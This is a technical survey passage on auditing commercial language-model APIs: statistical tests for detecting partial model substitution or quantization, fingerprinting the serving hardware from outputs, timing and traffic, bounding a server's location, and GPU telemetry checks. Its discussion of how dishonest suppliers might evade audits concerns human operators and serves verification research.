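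Equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to check whether a generic drug works like the original, reverses the burden of proof. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, develop tests of this kind for whole distributions. The tester chooses a margin θ, the smallest difference D that would matter, and starts by assuming that the difference is at least that large:

H0: D(P, Q) ≥ θ

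H1: D(P, Q) < θ

Rejecting H0 is now evidence that the two systems are similar. The false-alarm rate becomes the chance of wrongly declaring them equivalent, and too small a sample normally gives an inconclusive result instead of a pass.

The idea is easiest to see with accuracy. Suppose the tester considers two models equivalent if their accuracy on an exam differs by less than two percentage points. The tester runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the endpoint is at least two points worse and the other to rule out that it is at least two points better. Both must succeed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculates how many questions this takes:

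n = ((1.645 + 0.842)² × d) / m²

Here m is the margin and d is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The two constants correspond to a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%. On the exam MMLU, compressed models typically disagree with their originals on 14% of questions, so a margin of two points requires 2,164 questions and a margin of one point requires 8,656. These figures assume that the two models are equally accurate, and any real difference in accuracy raises the number of questions required.

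Disagreements between two models can cancel out in their overall accuracy. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics problems and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, although 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong between the first version and the second and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Showing that their accuracy was within two points would have taken 2,730 problems. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had a numerical margin set in advance.

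Equal accuracy is a weaker standard than equal distributions, since two models can get the same exam score and still write differently. Liu and Gandy apply the margin to the MMD, which measures the difference between distributions. One of their methods, based on a normal approximation, can declare equivalence too often when the margin is small. Another, based on resampling, controls the error rate but has less power.

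An MMD margin would also limit partial substitution. If a supplier answers a random share ε of requests with another model R, then

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR, so MMD(P, Q) = ε × MMD(P, R)

In the Yes, No and Maybe example, the squared discrepancy was 0.02, so the MMD was about 0.14. If a test showed that an endpoint's MMD from the trusted copy was below 0.05, the substitute in that example could be supplying at most about 35% of the endpoint's answers. A substitute closer to the original could be supplying more. The margin allowed by the test also has to be wide enough for honest suppliers to pass.

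Gao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Mei and colleagues all audited endpoints for differences, but none certified an endpoint as equivalent within a margin. Such a certificate would apply only to the prompts and period tested, not to any particular answer. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the MMD and rank tests check whether outputs fit a distribution, not whether they match a computation with a known random seed.

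## How many queries does it take to catch occasional substitution?

A supplier can save money by sending only some requests, say one in ten, to a cheaper model and the rest to the genuine one. Halving the share of replaced answers halves the saving, but it can quadruple the number of queries a tester needs to detect the substitution.

### A ceiling on every test

If the supplier decides at random for each request, the answers to a prompt follow the mixture from the previous section:

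Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

P stands for the genuine model, R for the substitute and ε for the substitute's share of requests. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two models are:

TV(P, R) = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − R(y)|

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the two models' probabilities for any set of answers. It is 0 if the models behave identically and 1 if they have no answer in common. In the Yes, No and Maybe example it is 0.1, because one source returns Maybe 10 percentage points more often than the other and Yes 10 points less often.

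Since Q − P = ε(R − P), the distance between the genuine model and the suspect endpoint is only ε × TV(P, R). This distance takes the place of δ in the general limit on a test's power from the first section. If a tester swaps m genuine answers for the suspect endpoint's, one at a time, each swap can raise the chance of a flag by at most ε × TV(P, R), so

power ≤ false-alarm rate + m × ε × TV(P, R)

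Suppose the distance between the models is 0.3 and the supplier replaces 1% of answers. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 95% then needs at least 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.3) = 300 queries. Even if the two models never gave the same answer, it would need at least 90. A real test may need far more. The tester can increase the distance by choosing prompts on which the models differ, but the supplier decides what fraction of answers to replace.

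### One telltale answer

Suppose a tester finds a question to which the substitute gives a particular odd answer 30% of the time and the genuine model never does. A single appearance of that answer then proves substitution. If a fraction ε of queries goes to the substitute, each reply has a probability of 0.3ε of being the odd answer, so the chance of missing it in m replies is (1 − 0.3ε)^m. This chance falls below 5% after 99 queries at ε = 10%, and after 998 at ε = 1%.

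Now suppose the genuine model gives the same answer 5% of the time. One appearance is weak evidence, so the tester has to measure how often the answer appears. At ε = 10%, the suspect endpoint gives it 7.5% of the time (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30%). Distinguishing 7.5% from 5%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, takes about 1,000 queries. At ε = 1%, the rate is 5.25%, and the tester needs about 84,000 queries.

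| Share of answers replaced | Genuine model never gives the telltale answer | Genuine model gives it 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 queries | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 998 queries | about 84,000 |

The second column follows from a standard approximation:

m ≈ 1.645² × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (ε(q − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the genuine model's rate (5%), q is the substitute's (30%) and p₁ is the rate at the suspect endpoint.

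In the first case, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, because the tester is only waiting for one event. In the second, it grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε². Among 84,000 honest answers, the telltale would appear about 4,200 times, with a standard deviation of 63. The dishonest endpoint would produce about 4,410, a surplus of 210. The expected surplus grows in proportion to the number of queries, while the random variation grows only with its square root. If each query contributes a tenth as much surplus, the tester needs about a hundred times as many queries to distinguish it from random variation.

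At the average price Bruckner paid for one-word answers, 84,000 queries would cost about $9. The larger obstacle is that the tester would be looking for a change of a quarter of a percentage point. If the honest supplier's chips or software raise the rate from 5% to 5.25%, the result looks the same as 1% substitution, and more queries would make the tester more confident in the false conclusion.

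Looking for a telltale answer takes fewer queries, but the tester also has to establish that the genuine model never gives it. Seeing no telltale in N reference answers shows, with 95% confidence, that the genuine model's telltale rate is below about 3/N. To keep the overall false-alarm rate of a 99-query test at 5%, the telltale rate has to be below 0.05/99, or about one in 2,000, so the tester needs around 6,000 reference answers. A model that samples its words at random gives almost any short answer some small probability, so there are few short answers it will never give.

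### Setting the number of queries in advance

Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that audited the shadow APIs) apply this reasoning in IRIS, a method they describe in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*. IRIS requests random output from an endpoint, such as eight random digits or 16 random zeros and ones, and checks it for biases that distinguish one model from another.

The tester collects labelled answers from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes. A classifier trained on these answers estimates the probability that an answer came from the genuine model, using features such as digit frequencies and the lengths of runs of repeated digits. An answer counts as a "tell" if this probability is below a threshold that the genuine model's answers rarely fall below. The tester then measures how often the genuine model and each substitute produce tells, chooses the smallest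 substitution rate ε worth catching, and calculates how many queries will give the desired power. Because this number is fixed before the first query to the suspect endpoint, the customer knows the price in advance and the tester cannot keep querying until the results look suspicious.

The team tried the method on 17 commercial and open models, which form 272 ordered pairs of a claimed model and a substitute. In 218 pairs, the substitute produced tells at least 15 percentage points more often than the genuine model. For these pairs, the researchers mixed real answers from both models and tested the mixture with 80 queries:

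| Share of answers from the substitute | Average share of tests that raised a flag |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

The averages leave out the 54 hardest pairs. Many of these were closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini or different sizes of Qwen3, which are natural choices for a supplier that wants to cut costs quietly. With 30% substitution, power reached 95% for 64% of the remaining 218 pairs, or about half of all 272.

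The false alarm rate also varied between pairs, averaging 1.7% but reaching 56% for one. A stricter calculation reduced that 56% to 39%.

Planning the number of queries worked less well than the theory suggests. In a separate check, Zhang and colleagues aimed for 90% power against 30% substitution and let the method choose the number of queries, which averaged 112. Power averaged 73%, and only 18% of the pairs reached the target. The researchers blame the small pilot, in which they estimated each pair's rates from only about 33 answers. A tester who wants a reliable query count has to collect more reference answers first.

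A test can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeatedly checking the results of an ordinary test as queries come in raises the false-alarm rate, but sequential tests account for the repeated checks. In one experiment with 30% substitution, a sequential version of IRIS stopped after an average of 28 queries for one substitute and 68 for another, and caught each more than 99% of the time.

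### Estimating the share

Once the rates are known, the tester can also estimate how much of the traffic the supplier has replaced:

ε̂ = (f − p₀) / (q − p₀)

Here f is the share of tells at the suspect endpoint. In the telltale example, an observed f of 7.5% gives (7.5 − 5) / (30 − 5) = 10%.

In the simulations, IRIS's average estimate for a pair was typically within about 4 percentage points of the truth. A single audit is noisier. In three live audits through OpenRouter, the team mixed in 30% of answers from a known substitute, and IRIS estimated 26%, 30% and 43%.

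The formula requires the substitute's rate q. If the tester does not know which model is the substitute, they can estimate only the product ε × (q − p₀), so a very different model used occasionally looks the same as a similar model used often. Setting q to 100% gives a lower bound on ε.

All these calculations assume that the supplier chooses a model independently for each request. A real gateway may send a whole session to one model, or switch models only at busy times. Zhang and colleagues simulated this kind of clustering for one pair of models at ε = 30%. When requests went to the same model in blocks of about 16, the power of an 80-query test fell from 100% to 77%. The 95% confidence intervals became far too narrow and contained the true share only 35% of the time. Spreading the queries over several sessions and days would give more independent observations.

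### When honest hosts differ

IRIS also produced the earlier finding that 14 of 15 pairs of hosts offering the same model differed. The team used OpenRouter to reach particular hosts of three models and collected 80 answers per prompt from each host. The only pair IRIS could not distinguish served Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits. It perfectly distinguished two hosts that both listed Mistral Nemo at 8 bits, so the listed precision did not explain every difference.

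Such differences can raise the rate of tells just as a hidden substitute would, which limits what the method can prove about partial substitution. The safest reference is a trusted endpoint with the same serving stack as the suspect endpoint, but an outsider will rarely have one.

The *KBF* team, which developed a competing method, ran IRIS's published code on 16 models, comparing each with itself, and got false alarms on four. They used the published decision rule, which assumes that an honest model produces tells 5% of the time. In the experiment with 17 models, the IRIS team had remeasured that rate for each model just before the test.

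### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting) tries to avoid this problem by using answers that stay the same when the software or instructions change. All models answer questions about common facts correctly, and no model answers consistently about very obscure ones. KBF uses facts between these extremes, on which a model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while other models often give a different one. For example, GPT-5.4 reliably gives 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane.

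The tester asks the genuine model to propose questions about obscure numerical facts in fields such as chemistry, astronomy and programming, then keeps those it answers consistently. The tester asks these again to measure how often the model disagrees with its own earlier answers. The test flags a suspect endpoint if it disagrees with those answers significantly more often than the genuine model does. In an experiment with four models, each repeated its own answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the preparation of the questions.

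The answers were stable enough that the test accepted all nine quantized endpoints the researchers tried. This helps avoid false alarms, but it also means the test will usually miss a supplier that secretly lowers the precision.

For partial substitution, the number of questions overstates the evidence. The audit puts up to ten questions in each request, and one model answers them all, so several hundred questions yield only a few dozen independent observations. The researchers therefore compared the share of mismatches in each request with the share in an earlier reference check. They replayed stored answers 10,000 times at each level of substitution and looked for the smallest share that the test caught 95% of the time. These are the results for substitutes in the same class as the claimed model:

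| Claimed model | Substitute | One round of questions | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | 35% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2 | 34% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2 | 42% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | 75% | 55% |

Budget substitutes could be caught at lower rates of substitution, 22% to 50% with one round and 15% to 34% with two. This helps the customer, because the substitutes that save the supplier the most money also tend to be easier to detect. Still, a supplier that replaced one answer in ten would probably have gone undetected in all eight pairs. *API-TAIL* can do better when the tester has the weights, but its power also falls quickly as substitution becomes rarer. Against Qwen3.8-Flash on short answers, it drops from 83% at 10% substitution to 29% at 5%.

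*KBF* also reports audits of 42 endpoints on 11 reseller platforms. The test flagged 12, of which 10 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one platform, Opus disagreed with the reference on 19.7% of questions, compared with 4.3% when the genuine model was checked against itself. If the cause was a substitute that disagreed with the reference on half the questions, it was answering about a third of the requests. A more similar model that disagreed on 19.7% of questions could have been answering all of them. The minimum share is about 16% of requests, which assumes a substitute that disagreed on every question. *KBF* does not identify the cause and says that establishing it would take independent evidence.

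### Small differences, mixed in at random

The hardest case combines a low ε with a substitute that closely resembles the original. Cai and colleagues first tested the resemblance, training classifiers to distinguish text generated by four models from text generated by their 8-bit versions. With 10,000 training examples from each version, accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, about chance level. Earlier research had reached about 98% with the same kind of classifier on unrelated models, and about 80% on models of different sizes from one family.

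The team then tried random mixing. It used the test of Gao and colleagues on two Llama models with 70 billion weights, for which the test had some power to detect a complete switch to 8-bit weights. When the 8-bit version supplied only 20% of the answers, power fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Power falls this steeply because the test measures the squared discrepancy between two sets of answers, which is proportional to the square of the substituted share. At 20% substitution, the squared discrepancy is only 4% of its value under a complete switch.

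That result applies to one test and one set of prompts, and better prompts can make some quantized models easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of small Qwen3 models by asking for 16 random bits. The 4-bit version was detectable in 35% of answers from the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) and in every answer from the model with 4 billion weights. But 4-bit weights are a cruder approximation than the 8-bit weights that Cai and colleagues tested.

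Log-probabilities would help, but Cai and colleagues noted that a supplier can withhold them, or return genuine ones only when it suspects an audit. They concluded that no software method available to customers worked reliably against a determined supplier, so they recommended trusted hardware, which lets a customer rely on the chip's manufacturer instead of the supplier.

### Queries that look like a test

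The mixture formula assumes that the supplier treats test queries like any others. If the supplier recognises some of them and always sends those to the genuine model, the tester sees a smaller ε than ordinary customers do. Recognising half of the test queries halves the ε that the tester sees, so a test that relies on counting needs about four times as many queries.

Standard benchmarks and questions about a model's identity are the easiest to recognise, because they are public and rarely change. Requests for random digits also stand out. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple text filter could spot most of their prompts, even after rewording. They suggest putting the request inside an ordinary task, such as asking for a reply that starts with a short random code. In a trial, they asked five commercial models for random bits as part of a line in a device log, and eight answers were still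 enough to identify every model. But the tester has to collect new reference answers for each wording, because the wording changes the biases in the answers.

Factual questions are easier to disguise, since people ask them often and a tester can keep generating new ones. *KBF* reports a version that sends one naturally worded question per request and extracts the number from the reply. This version caught all ten substitutions in a small trial, with no false alarms in five controls.

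Making test queries look ordinary does not help if the supplier chooses the model by subject or difficulty. Customers who want to know whether substitution affects their own traffic should therefore test with requests like the ones they normally send, at the times they normally send them.

### What an audit says about one past answer

Suppose an audit correctly finds that a supplier replaces 10% of answers, and a customer wants to know whether a particular reply from last week was one of them. If the supplier was doing the same thing last week, Bayes' rule gives the probability:

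P(substitute | y) = εR(y) / ((1 − ε)P(y) + εR(y))

If both models were equally likely to give the reply, the probability that it came from the substitute stays at 10%. If it was the telltale reply, which the substitute gives 30% of the time and the genuine model 5%, the probability rises to 40%, so the genuine model is still the more likely source. Any other reply lowers the probability slightly, to about 8%.

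*API-TAIL* calls partial substitution "invisible in any single response", though an answer that the genuine model would almost never produce is an exception. The supplier may also have changed its system between the reply and the audit. A clean result does not show that a particular reply was genuine either, since a supplier that replaces 5% of answers will usually pass an 80-query test.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that suppliers store and commit to a few values from their computations, so that an auditor can have selected requests verified later. Verifying an answer takes hundreds of times as long as producing it, so the method checks fewer than one request in 100,000. Even if every check were conclusive, an auditor would need 299 checks, drawn from about 30 million requests, for a 95% chance of catching a supplier that substitutes 1% of the time. The reply a customer is worried about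 would almost certainly go unchecked unless someone asked for it specifically.

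## Can outputs and timing reveal the hardware?

A customer who pays for answers from an Nvidia H100 may want to check that the supplier isn't using a cheaper chip, and a regulator may want to know which country a chip is in. Different types of chip round numbers differently, which leaves small traces in a model's answers. A tester who knows the exact model and can copy the supplier's likely set-up can sometimes identify the type of chip from text alone. Identifying an individual chip requires running code on it.

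### Why the same weights give different numbers

Single precision, a common 32-bit number format, keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100,000,000 it can represent only multiples of 8, so adding 1 changes nothing. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Language models often use BF16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, and *The Blind Spots of Detection* (2026) notes that rounding errors are larger at such low precision. In BF16, even (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0.

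Most numbers inside a model are sums of thousands of products. To save time, a chip splits each sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the results. The exact sum of 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1 is 2, but in single precision the result depends on the order of addition. Adding the numbers from left to right gives 1. Adding the first two, then the last two, and combining the results gives 0. Pairing the two large numbers and the two small ones gives 2.

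The split depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the chip. Engineers write different kernels for different chips, and a kernel may also change the split with the batch size. For example, in attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, the number of requests in the batch determines how many pieces the kernel uses, according to *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026). These kernels still give the same output whenever the whole input is the same, according to *LLM-42* (2026). Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' finding that changes in batch size affect ordinary processors and Google's TPUs as well as GPUs, the graphics chips that run most AI models. Engineers can write kernels that always add in the same order, but this slowed every operation measured in *CoRun* (2026).

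A rounding error rarely changes the chosen token, because the top score is usually well ahead. It can change the token when two scores are nearly tied, as in the World Cup question, where switching from SGLang to TensorRT-LLM on an H100 raised the probability of Yes from 50% to 56%. With SGLang on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, Wimbauer and colleagues got 38%. At temperature zero, the A100 system would answer No and the TensorRT-LLM system would answer Yes. The A100 system also used a different attention kernel, so the chip may not be the only cause.

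These probabilities correspond to gaps of −0.5, 0 and 0.25 between the scores for Yes and No. The gaps are probably round because the model ran in BF16, which stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. One rounding step can therefore change the answer when the scores are close. In a longer answer, every later token depends on the changed one, so the rest of the text can be completely different.

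Such changes mostly cancel out in a benchmark average. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) ran the same models on several types of chip. For one large Qwen model, the rate of made-up answers differed by up to 2.58 percentage points between chip types, but also by 2.38 points between two servers with the same type of chip. A tester who wants to identify the chip has to look at individual answers or scores.

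### Recognising a chip from its scores

Earlier researchers distinguished four types of ordinary processor by making images that a model labelled differently on each. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, extended the idea to GPUs and language models. They asked each model for random words, recorded the 256 highest scores at each token, and trained a classifier on the digits of those scores.

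The researchers first assumed white-box access, meaning that the tester knows the model and can run it on every candidate system. In the hardest of their main tests, the classifier had to choose between 18 combinations of three GPUs, two 16-bit number formats (BF16 and the more precise FP16) and three attention kernels. It was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It made no mistakes on the BF16 systems but averaged 68% on the FP16 ones. With just two GPUs and everything else fixed, accuracy was 100%.

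The black-box results were much weaker. The researchers trained the classifier on some language models and tested it on others, as a tester would have to with an unknown model. Accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, where guessing would give 25%. The classifier also chose only among four number formats, not chips, and it still used the scores, which many suppliers withhold. The study therefore does not show that anyone can identify the chip behind an unknown language model.

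Some hardware differences can go undetected even with white-box access. In tests with image models, Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish two Nvidia cards with very similar specifications, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti. Changing the version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, made no measurable difference either. The tester also has to match the supplier's batch size, which an outsider usually cannot know.

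### Thirty systems and nothing but text

In May 2026, Wimbauer and colleagues showed that text can be enough to reveal the hardware if the tester knows the model and its system prompt. They built 30 systems from four serving programs (vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and LMDeploy), six attention kernels and three Nvidia GPUs (the H100, the A100 and the smaller L4). On each system, they ran three models with 3 to 7 billion weights.

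The researchers wrote four kinds of prompt to expose rounding errors at different stages of the computation. Some asked the model to recall a string of rare characters from the start of a text. Others asked a yes-or-no question, which takes only one token to answer. A third group hid a number in a very long text, which the software has to process in several parts. The rest asked the model to repeat a sentence 100 times, which makes the software reuse stored results. For these, the researchers counted the repetitions. They turned each answer into a number between 0 and 1 and trained separate classifiers to identify the program, the kernel and the GPU.

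At temperature zero, every classifier was right every time. As few as 113 prompts were enough to identify all three components, and about ten were enough to identify the serving program. But the classifiers had already been given each of the 30 systems' responses, so the task was largely one of matching outputs to known answers.

Accuracy fell when the models sampled their answers at random, even though the researchers asked each prompt 50 times:

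| Component | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% | 25% |
| Attention kernel | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% | 17% |
| GPU | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% | 33% |

These are averages over the three models. At a temperature of 0.6, the GPU classifier was right 77% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B but only about half the time with the other two. Repeating the queries more than 10 to 20 times brought little improvement.

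The tester also needs to know the temperature. When the classifiers were trained at one non-zero temperature and tested at another, they identified the GPU only 34% to 42% of the time, barely better than guessing. Testing on a new batch size reduced accuracy less. After training on batches of 32, 64 and 128 requests, the classifiers identified the GPU in batches of 256 with 97% accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, 85% for Llama 3.2 and 68% for Qwen3-4B. These tests used temperature zero and a fixed batch size, whereas the batch size at a commercial endpoint changes from moment to moment.

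A bigger obstacle is that the tester has to build a copy of every candidate system. A classifier trained on the H100, A100 and L4 can only return one of those three, even if the supplier uses something else. Wimbauer and colleagues accept that the method may not work at all against companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose serving software outsiders cannot reproduce. A supplier could also hide the traces by adding a little noise to the computation, though this would reduce consistency somewhat, or slow testing by limiting how many prompts each customer can send.

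The method therefore suits only narrow cases, such as when a host openly serves a known open-weight model with standard software and promises H100s. Even then, the tester has to verify the model first. If the host has secretly quantized the weights, the quantization will shift the close answers, and the classifier will still output a chip label.

### What response times add

Response time depends on the chip as well as on the amount of text. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, modelled this for Mistral Small, an open-weight model, in order to estimate its energy use:

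time = β₀ + β₁I + β₂I² + β₃O + β₄IO

I is the number of input tokens and O the number of output tokens. The squared term arises because attention compares every input token with the others. The researchers fitted the formula to Mistral's own service, after subtracting an estimate of network delay, and to 15 set-ups of their own. They then calculated the typical difference between each set-up's predicted times and the service's. These were the five closest:

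| Set-up | Batch size | Typical difference from Mistral's service |
|---|---|---|
| Two H200s | 1 | 1.9 seconds |
| Four H100s | 1 | 3.4 seconds |
| Four H200s | 1 | 3.5 seconds |
| Two H200s | 2 | 5.0 seconds |
| Four H100s | 2 | 7.1 seconds |

For comparison, the fitted formula gives about 12.5 seconds for a request with 100,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens on Mistral's service.

Two H200s fit best, but this is not evidence that Mistral uses them. Doubling the batch size on the same two H200s worsened the match more than switching to four H100s did. The best match also implies that the service handles one request at a time, which is unlikely for a busy commercial service. Krupp and colleagues point out that different hardware can produce similar times.

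A very fast reply may rule out a slow chip, provided that the supplier has not switched to a smaller model or spread the work over more chips. But a slow reply rules out very little, because the supplier may be busy or may have added a delay.

### What encrypted traffic adds

Many services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but not the size, direction and timing of the packets, so someone watching the connection can look for patterns in them. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts 100 times each to ten models and recorded the traffic from these 60,000 exchanges. A classifier identified the model from this traffic with an average accuracy of 97.7%.

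The most useful clues came from bursts, which are runs of packets travelling in the same direction. In a smaller version of the test, burst measurements alone gave 94% accuracy, compared with 67% for packet timing. The server sent each chunk of text as a separate message, so packet sizes reflected the length of each chunk and the software's formatting.

This provides little evidence about hardware. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on a single server with two H100s, so differences between chips could not have helped the classifier. They interpret the pattern as a fingerprint of the whole deployed system, including the model's training and way of writing. For example, the classifier easily distinguished two models built on the same Qwen base. To find out whether traffic reveals the chip, researchers would have to run one model on several chips with the same software.

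Rewording the prompts reduced the fingerprints' accuracy from 93% to 70%, and changing the temperature reduced it to between 75% and 89%. Accuracy was still 92% with 20 candidate models instead of ten, but the true model was always among them. The team ran the models and recorded the traffic on the same server, so the data lack the delays of a long internet route. A real network can also merge packets, and a gateway may repackage the whole stream.

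A customer who already has the text gains little from analyzing the packets. The main risk is to privacy, since an internet provider could learn which model someone is using without decrypting anything.

### How far away can the machine be?

Timing is better evidence of distance, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 kilometres per second. If a reply arrives after a time t, the machine that sent it can be no farther away than

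r = ½ × t × 200,000 km/s

A machine reached through fibre can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. Radio and laser links through air or space are faster, so the strict limit is 150 kilometres per millisecond. Measurements from several places narrow down the location, because the machine must be within range of all of them.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested whether network timing could verify the location of rented GPUs. For a server with an Nvidia B200, they used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices, and discarded one that reported a physically impossible time. The nearest remaining probe measured 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the server within 79 kilometres of it. Together, the probes placed the server within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out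 all 11 false locations they tested. Another server, supposedly in Sofia, had no suitable reference point nearby, so the tightest distance limit was 3,168 kilometres and the test could not rule out Reykjavik.

An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than a signal can travel the distance. A short round trip therefore shows that whatever sent the reply is nearby, but a long one could be due to either distance or a deliberate delay.

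The test also does not show which machine replied. An AI company's address may lead to a small server in the customer's city, which answers a simple network test itself but forwards prompts to another continent. The customer could instead time the model's answer, which includes the prompt's trip to the chip and back, but that time also includes computing. According to the formula that Krupp and colleagues fitted to Mistral's service, processing 10,000 input tokens takes about 200 milliseconds. If the customer cannot separate computing time from travel time, a 200-millisecond wait means the chip could be up to 20,000 kilometres away, which is anywhere on Earth. Shorter prompts give tighter limits, but rarely tight enough to identify a country.

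### Puzzles that the operator has to run

An operator who cooperates can run test programs on the chip itself. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents four such tests for cases where an inspector trusts neither the GPU nor the computer controlling it. The inspector sends a puzzle that the operator cannot predict, then checks both the answer and how long it took.

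In the first puzzle, the GPU searches for an input whose hash, a scrambled number that is easy to compute but hard to predict, is below a target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p attempts on average. Luck makes the times vary widely, so the inspector needs many rounds. The second puzzle is a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra processors cannot speed up a single chain. Its times vary much less than those of the first puzzle.

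Another puzzle has the GPU multiply large matrices, which uses the same specialised circuits as most AI work. The inspector can check the product C = AB without repeating the multiplication, by choosing a random vector v and testing whether

A(Bv) = Cv

For n-by-n matrices, this check takes on the order of n² steps, compared with n³ for ordinary multiplication. With exact arithmetic and random vectors of zeros and ones, a wrong product passes one check at most half the time, and all five of five checks at most about 3% of the time. GPUs round their results, so the inspector has to allow for small errors.

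All three puzzles generally took longer when a language model was running on the same GPU. Longer times can therefore suggest that a chip is busy with other work, but they can't show which model it is running.

The last test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The operator loads a large block of random data onto the chip. At an unpredictable moment, the inspector asks for a calculation that needs scattered parts of that data. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's main memory to free up space, the calculation takes longer. With 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds, enough to notice over a network. When Monfared and colleagues ran a Qwen model with 72 billion weights on the same chip, part of the data no longer fitted and the delay was detectable.

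The memory test used little extra power, but it occupied 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of a standard H100's memory. It would therefore suit an agreement to keep a chip idle better than a service that must keep answering customers. The researchers set no formal thresholds and did not measure how often the test raised false alarms or missed violations.

An operator could keep one H100 for the tests and serve customers from other chips, so passing the tests shows at most that the operator had a suitable chip available at the time. Monfared and colleagues suggest adding a calculation whose rounding errors reveal the model of GPU, but a second GPU of the same model would produce the same errors.

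### From a type of chip to its owner

Recognising an individual chip requires finer measurements. A GPU contains dozens or hundreds of processing units, and each takes a slightly different time to read from the shared memory. A customer who rents the whole GPU can run a program that measures and maps these times.

The broad pattern of memory access times reveals the type of chip. Alpay and Alpay found that the 148 processing units of a B200 fall into two groups of 74, because Nvidia builds the chip from two pieces of silicon. Reading memory took about 278 clock cycles within one piece and 308 across the two. An older V100 showed no such split, so a host that charged for a B200 but supplied a V100 would have trouble passing a timing test.

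Smaller irregularities can distinguish two chips of the same type. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two L40s whose average reading times were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles. The differences between individual units had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, while the measurement noise was only 0.006 cycles. A classifier told the two chips apart every time, but a national register would have to distinguish many thousands. Alpay and Alpay also report perfect accuracy, but they compared two different products, which is an easier task. Their map of one chip stayed almost unchanged during six hours of heavy use.

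Alpay and Alpay argue that such a map also solves the forwarding problem, because a nearby stand-in could not reproduce the real chip's map. But in their B200 test, the probes timed a reply from the server's network port, not from the GPU, so a nearby machine could answer the probes while a distant GPU supplied the map.

Closing this gap requires the timed reply to contain something only the right chip can produce. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes recording each chip's manufacturing differences before sale. Servers in known places would later have the chip repeat the measurement, and check both the result and the delay. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would instead use the secret key built into advanced chips, which can also sign statements about the chip. With either method, each millisecond of uncertainty about the chip's computing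 time adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance.

Someone who only sends prompts to an endpoint can do none of this, because the supplier does not let customers run their own programs on the GPU. The text methods at best identify a type of chip, and thousands of companies may own chips of that type.

Even a perfect fingerprint only shows that a chip is the same one measured earlier. The fingerprint stays the same when the owner sells the chip or rents it out, so establishing who owns or controls the chip takes sales records and contracts. Location checks are entering commercial use. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia requires specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are. A customer who knows where a GPU is still can't tell whether it answered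 their prompt.

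## Can an auditor who holds the weights recheck the computation?

An auditor who holds a model's weights can check a particular answer by running the model on the same prompt and seeing whether it would have produced that answer. This can detect changes that comparisons of whole distributions often miss, including a switch to 8-bit weights. But the supplier usually has to cooperate, and the auditor has to see the prompt.

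### Replaying an answer

Rounding differences make it unlikely that an honest rerun will reproduce a long text exactly. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the batch size altered the next token 0.32% to 0.59% of the time in two Llama models. At those rates, 80% to 95% of 500-token answers would differ in at least one token.

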